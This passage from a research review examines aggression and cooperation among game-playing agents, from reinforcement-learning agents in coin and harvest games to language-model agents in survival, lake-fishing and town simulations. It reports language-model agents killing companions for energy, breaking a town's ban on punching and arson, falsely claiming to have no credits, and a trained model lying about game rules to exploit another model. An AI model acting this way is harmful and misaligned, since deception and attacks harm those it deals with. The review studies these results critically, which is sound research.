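Players in Guo and colleagues' coin game stole far less with a common reward than with individual rewards. The paper counts the coins that players collected in their own colour, and the number of thefts can be calculated from the total score, because each of these coins adds 1 and each theft subtracts 1. With individual rewards, players collected about 101 coins of their own colour but scored 39, so they must have taken about 62 of each other's. That is 38 per cent of all the coins they picked up, compared with about half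 for players that ignored colour. With a common reward, they collected 164 of their own and scored 164, so there was almost no theft.

If players collected about 163 coins in total at every ratio, thefts fell to about 35 at a ratio of 0.25 and to about one at 0.5. At a ratio of k, stealing a coin is worth 1 − 2k to the thief, and leaving it for its owner is worth k. Leaving the coin is better once k exceeds one third, which predicts a change between 0.25 and 0.5. Here the higher total reward does reflect less harm, because every theft lowers it by a known amount.

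### Partners and anticipation

Agents that learn to be peaceful together may depend on one another's restraint. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the researchers formed groups of seven agents in Commons Harvest, mixing restrained policies trained with reward sharing and selfish policies trained without it, and compared what each type collected. An agent always did better with the selfish policy, however many of the seven were restrained. The restrained policies had worked well together during training, but they gave other agents no reason to show restraint.

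Training with varied partners might make agents more robust. In McKee and colleagues' mixed populations, agents regularly played with others that had different targets, so they could not rely on one fixed division of labour. However, the reported scores come from groups drawn from the same population the agents trained in. A stronger test would place these agents with selfish agents they had not trained with, and record both the shots they fire and the hits they receive. Guo and colleagues' main PPO results give even less evidence about behaviour with unfamiliar partners, because all the agents share one network.

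Agents could also take into account how their opponents learn, which the independent learners of Leibo and colleagues do not. An opponent-aware learner would estimate how its behaviour affects the rival's next update. If θ₁ and θ₂ stand for the two agents' network settings, the first agent tries to improve

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where V₁ is its expected reward and Δθ₂ is the change it expects in the rival.

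Agents that anticipate how their actions affect others' learning could become more peaceful or more aggressive. An agent has a reason to hold fire if it expects its shots to teach a rival to shoot back, but it has a reason to fire, even at an immediate loss, if it expects them to teach the rival to stay away from the apples. Willis and colleagues mention a related method in which agents learn to pay others to influence their learning, which raises the paying agent's reward. That is evidence that anticipation can benefit an agent, but it doesn't show whether anticipation would make agents fire their beams more or less.

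### Binding contracts

With reward sharing, an agent gives away a fixed fraction of everything it earns. A contract can instead make the transfer depend on particular actions. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game begins, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. Agents remain free to act as they like, but they can't avoid the contract's reward transfers, which happen automatically.

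In Gathering, a contract could require an agent to compensate any rival it tags. In the scarce-apples example, compensation above 1.5 apples makes the attack unprofitable. It should stay below the victim's loss of 2.5 apples, because otherwise an agent could gain by stepping into the beam. A penalty of the same size would deter the attacker equally well, but the victim would get nothing if an attack happened anyway.

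Christoffersen and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind can lead selfish agents to the best total outcome. The proof assumes that agents see the full state of the game, that a wide enough range of contracts is available and that only one agent proposes contracts. The result may fail if two or more agents can propose. The proof does not directly cover Gathering, because agents there see only part of the map.

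The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including Harvest and Cleanup. In the Harvest contract, an agent transfers some of its reward to the other agents when it takes an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. The researchers chose this rule by hand, and the agents negotiated only the size of the transfer. In the version of the method that worked best in complex games, agents spent most of their training under random contracts and then learned which ones to propose and accept.

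The baselines included agents that learned separately, agents that could give each other rewards without a contract, and a central controller that chose everyone's actions. With four or eight agents in Harvest, contracts led to a higher total reward than separate learning and at least matched the central controller. With two agents, separate learning did best because the map was large enough for them to keep out of each other's way. The results show that contracts can prevent overpicking, but not whether they reduce attacks, because Christoffersen and colleagues disabled the beam in Harvest.

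A contract that ended all attacks could still favor the agent that proposes it. Without one, two selfish agents in the Gathering table fight and get 71 apples each instead of 100. The proposer can demand up to 29 of the other agent's 100 apples as a term of the contract, because that agent would still get the 71 it expects from fighting. If the proposer takes all 29, it ends up with 129 apples and the other agent with 71.

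## Language model agents given an attack action

The agents in the earlier sections learned from the game's rewards whether to fire. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, usually enter a game without any practice. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, then to follow instructions. To use it as an agent, researchers describe the game in a written prompt, and the model replies with its next action. Its network does not change during play, so what it tends to do with a weapon depends on its earlier training and on the prompt, including any record of the game so far.

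These language model agents have no learning curve to inspect and no early period of random firing to serve as a baseline. Experimenters have to vary the wording of the prompt along with other conditions.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed eight models in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Energy works as follows:

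- Moving one square takes 2 units, while staying put or sending a message takes 1.
- An energy source gives 50 units to the agent that steps on it and then disappears.
- Producing a new agent takes 150 units.
- An agent can share any amount of its energy with another agent nearby.
- An agent can attack a nearby agent, which kills it and gives the attacker its energy.
- An agent that runs out of energy dies.

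The prompt describes no penalty for attacking. The agent can also attack and move in the same step, because it fills in a form with separate lines for its next action, any sharing, any attack, a message and notes for its memory. An agent that fires in Gathering gives up a move, but here the attacker loses only its companion.

In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each in a world without energy sources. An agent can last about 20 steps if it stays still and about ten if it keeps moving. Taking the other's 20 units at the start would double these times, but the attacker would still die unless energy arrived from outside. Each agent's observation covers only the five-by-five area around it, so it doesn't show that the rest of the world has no energy either. In many trials the two searched together until both died.

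Masumori and Ikegami ran the test with their default prompt and again with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacks, default prompt | Attacks, "game" prompt | Sharing, default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
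| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% |

The paper does not give the number of trials per model and prompt, but it was almost certainly six. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the published means and standard deviations for sharing also fit six trials. For example, GPT-4o under the game prompt shared 0.5 times per trial on average, with a standard deviation of 1.22. One trial with three shares and five with none would produce these figures.

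GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials under the default prompt and in one of six under the game prompt. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the default-prompt rate runs from about 36 to nearly 100 per cent. Zero attacks in six trials is also weak evidence about a single model, since a model that attacks in 30 per cent of trials would produce that result about 12 per cent of the time. But five models never attacked in a combined 60 trials under the two prompts, so as a group they clearly differed from GPT-4o under the default prompt.

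### The claims and the table

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, and they attribute attack rates above 80 per cent to "the strongest models", but only GPT-4o reached such a rate. Elsewhere they name GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the larger models, yet the first two never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, attacked as often as Pro under the default prompt. Neither size nor strength explains this pattern, just as network size alone did not determine how aggressive agents became in the 2017 experiments.

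The paper also describes the results as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". That claim is hard to test because Masumori and Ikegami count attacking as self-preservation, sharing as preservation of the other, and reproduction as a further survival strategy, so almost anything an agent did would support it. A second experiment makes a single instinct less plausible. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure that lay beyond a deadly poison zone. If one drive to stay alive explained both behaviours, the models that killed for energy should also have avoided the poison. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which attacked in half of the two-agent trials, always went for the treasure, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, which never attacked, went for it in only a third of trials.

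Some agents wrote about survival before they attacked. One sent its victim the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But the prompt asks every agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", so such statements are partly a response to that request and do not establish what caused the attacks.

The test also does not isolate the effect of scarcity. In worlds with food, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, but those runs had up to 60 agents and lasted 1,000 steps. A controlled test would use the same two agents and the same prompt, with food nearby.

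GPT-4o attacked less under the game prompt than under the default prompt, which Masumori and Ikegami take as a sign that its attacks under the default prompt were about survival rather than play. The added sentence may instead have led the model to continue a different kind of text, since people write about players in games differently from how they write about people in danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour did not change, while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking under the game prompt. The paper's text mistakenly says that Flash was peaceful under the default prompt.

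The fall of 67 percentage points after a change of one sentence suggests that neither figure measures a fixed trait of GPT-4o. But with six trials in each condition, the fall could be due to chance. If the sentence had no effect, about 8 per cent of such experiments would show a gap at least this wide. GPT-4o's result is also the most striking of eight models, and the chance that at least one of the eight would show such a gap is higher than 8 per cent.

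### Whether a listed attack invites its use

The default prompt states that agents can "attack and kill other agents in your local view to get their energy". This sentence both makes the attack available and gives a reason to use it. At every step, the form includes a question about attacks, and the agent's status report has a line for who has attacked it. A model trained on many descriptions of games may enter an attack because games that mention a weapon usually involve using it.

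In preliminary runs, Masumori and Ikegami tried the wordings "attack and eliminate" and plain "attack" and found similar behaviour. They changed the verb in those runs but describe no version of the prompt without the reason to attack. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), another simulation with language models, uses a prompt that lists fighting and robbing along with their drawbacks: a fight always takes one unit of the attacker's health, and either action can fail. Running both kinds of prompt in the same world would show how much the agents' behaviour depends on the Sugarscape prompt mentioning only the benefit.

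Removing the attack from the prompt altogether would be a poor control. If attacks disappeared, the model might simply not have known that they were possible. Three other changes would be more informative:

| Change | What it would mean if attacks stayed as common |
|---|---|
| Delete "to get their energy" | Models do not need to read a reason |
| State that an attack yields no energy | The energy is not the cause |
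| Put food beside both agents | Scarcity is not the cause |

The second change, which corresponds to the harmless beam proposed earlier for Gathering, would answer the question most directly. An experimenter could also add a pointless action to the list, such as ringing a bell. If models often rang the bell, some of their attacks probably came from a habit of using whatever actions the prompt lists. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), which concerns how far default options and suggestions shift language models' choices, gives some reason to expect this.

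*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) comes close to such a control. Five agents fish a shared lake, and each needs seven units of fish per round. They write laws as short programs and vote on them, and a law can expel a member. In the harshest version, the lake can sustain a catch of only 28 units per round, enough for four agents. Voting to expel a peer is less clearly aggressive than killing one for energy, because it may save the rest of the group, but it does remove another agent.

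Rehm held one expulsion law fixed and added different notes to the ballot. Eight models from four companies voted, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each note appeared on 480 ballots, half of which concerned the expulsion of a peer. The notes changed approval of expelling a peer by these amounts:

| Note added to the ballot | Change in approval |
|---|---|
| The rules permit expulsion | Little effect |
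| Agents have a duty to the community | +6 points |
| Agents should act in their own interest | +13 points |
| The expelled agent will not survive | −10 points |
| Expulsion requires evidence and a prior warning | −28 points |

Telling voters that expulsion was allowed therefore did not make them much more likely to support it. This is limited evidence against the idea that mentioning an action is enough to encourage it, because every ballot already proposed an expulsion, so the voters knew of the option without the note.

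Wording had its largest effect when the law would expel the voter itself. In the harshest version of the lake, voters approved their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time after the note about duty and 2.5 per cent after the note about self-interest. These results come from far more data than the Sugarscape trial, so they are much better evidence that behaviour under one prompt does not reveal a stable disposition.

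The voters also responded to scarcity, although they had not learned to do so from rewards in the game. Rehm compared a law that would expel an agent in a later round with an otherwise identical law that would raise that agent's catch limit. The expulsion law got 22.6 points less approval when fish were plentiful, but about the same approval when the lake could not feed everyone. Agents in Gathering needed millions of steps to learn a comparable response to scarcity, whereas a language model can infer it from a description or copy it from similar situations in its training text.

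Approval also depended on how the ballot presented the expulsion. Voters approved it 8.3 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent that would be expelled immediately, and 54.7 per cent of the time when the expulsion took effect later and the ballot named nobody. Two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed law mentioned the expulsion in their explanations, so voters had not overlooked it.

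The format of a prompt can change how often language models cooperate. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of identical models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They gave the models the same strategic character in different formats. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of choices with a plain version of the character and in 23.0 per cent with a descriptive version. Changing how the prompt framed the game shifted cooperation by 3 to 19 percentage points, depending on the model.

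Against fixed strategies, the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average instead of 75. When two copies of a model play each other, a small initial push towards defection can provoke defection in return, which then continues. The two agents in the Sugarscape trial could also react to each other, and one attacker's stated reason was that the other had already attacked it. If the published rate of 83.3 per cent counts trials in which either agent attacked, each agent had only about a 59 per cent chance of attacking, assuming that they acted independently.

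### Newer models in a longer simulation

Newer models have replaced all eight in the Sugarscape study, and no published work appears to have repeated its two-agent trial with the newer models. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) uses a similar world with food and attacks and gives agents no hints on how to behave, but it also tests an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The closest test with newer models is Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*. Ten agents live for 15 days in a simulated town where they must earn energy to stay alive. They have more than 120 tools, among them tools for punching, stealing and arson. The rules forbid all three, and the prohibition appears in the town's constitution, in the prompt and in the descriptions of the tools. In four towns all ten agents ran on the same model, and a fifth town mixed the models. The share of actions that broke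 these rules was as follows:

| Model | Alone | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

A low attack rate can have different causes in different models. The GPT-5-mini agents barely attacked, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive, and all of them died within a week. Their low rate may reflect a lack of capability more than restraint. The Claude agents all survived and used many of the other tools, so the fact that they never attacked is better evidence of a tendency not to. They may still have been obeying the prohibition on attacking, and running a town without it would show whether they were. The Claude town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which agents who still had credits begged for more by claiming to have none.

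Akkil and colleagues attribute the tenfold drop for Grok to the more peaceful population around it. This seems plausible, but an agent among peaceful neighbours also has fewer attacks to answer. In a small example of retaliation from the simulation *TerraLingua* (2026), one agent repeatedly took energy from another, which then took some back and described this as self-defence. Distinguishing the two explanations for Grok would require counting first strikes and retaliation separately.

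The suggestion that Claude agents learned to break rules from their neighbours is based on three violations in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent. Rates differed much more among the three agents in the mixed town that ran on Gemini 3 Flash, which broke the rules in 7.8, 3.1 and 0.6 per cent of their actions. These three had different roles and histories, so the model did not determine how often an agent attacked, even within one town.

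The published figures come from one representative run per town, although the researchers report broadly similar outcomes in repeated runs. They also chose cheaper versions of most companies' models. The counts are somewhat uncertain, since *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a web page by Emergence AI, the company behind the study, lists 352 crimes for the mixed town, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The company, which sells AI agents, says it does not present the results as causal claims about the models.

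### Training language models in games with conflicting interests

Developers can also train a language model on the rewards of a game, which makes it more like the agents in Gathering. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) did this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. Their method runs several games from the same starting conditions and makes a model's choices more likely if they earned it more reward than it got in the other games. Each model learns independently from its own reward.

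They used three two-player games. The first is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the options are called A and B, so that the models do not simply recognise it. In the second, players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation. In each round, the players divide ten coins. Each player has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each claims a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to the claims.

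The pair earns the most, 100 points per round, if the player who values the coins more gets them all. Each player then averages 50 points, because the valuable hand switches between the players. If both always claim everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5.

After training on individual reward, every model family played greedily in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started out more cooperative but became greedy during training. In Trust-and-Split, pairs of trained models reported their hands honestly, then each claimed all the coins. Earlier training on human text had given the models some inclination to cooperate, but training on the game's rewards overrode it.

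A trained model could also exploit one that had not trained in the game. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, which they gave little time to reason. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes misstated the rules, for instance by claiming that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to itself, and the large model accepted this. A single run against GPT-5 nano led to similar exploitation.

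These results show that ordinary training can increase exploitative play, but greedy claims are not attacks, and none of the three games lets a player remove or injure the other. Researchers could test for aggression more directly by training models in the Sugarscape world, with the energy they collect as the reward, and comparing how often they attack before and after training, both when food is scarce and when it is plentiful.

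*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models on games such as Avalon, in which players have to work out one another's hidden roles, and found that the change in social behaviour depended on the reward. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), models were prompted to write either collective or selfish strategies. When successful strategies spread through larger groups, with no further training of the models, the selfish ones came to dominate and the groups did poorly.

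Training had the opposite result when Piche and colleagues rewarded each model for the total that both players earned. Pairs of these models averaged 49.9 points each in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against greedy opponents, however, they got only 17.5 points while their opponents got 50.6. Like the guilty agents of Hughes and colleagues, they did well with each other but were easy to exploit.

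A third method, Advantage Alignment, takes the opponent's learning into account. An advantage is how much better an action turned out than expected. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(t). The method replaces this with

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

Here A₂(t) is the other player's advantage, β sets the strength of the extra term, and the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The sum is positive when the agent has recently done well, so training favours actions that also help the other player, and negative when the agent has done badly, so training favours actions that hurt the other player. The result resembles tit for tat, where a player cooperates at first and then copies the other's last move.

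Models trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1. In Trust-and-Split they averaged 41.6 points with each other. Against greedy opponents they averaged 26.2 points, while the opponents got 30.0. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 points to the cooperators' 37.1. The training was unreliable, since two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo 3, failed. But when the researchers froze the successful models and trained a new selfish learner against them, the learner could not exploit them and became cooperative.
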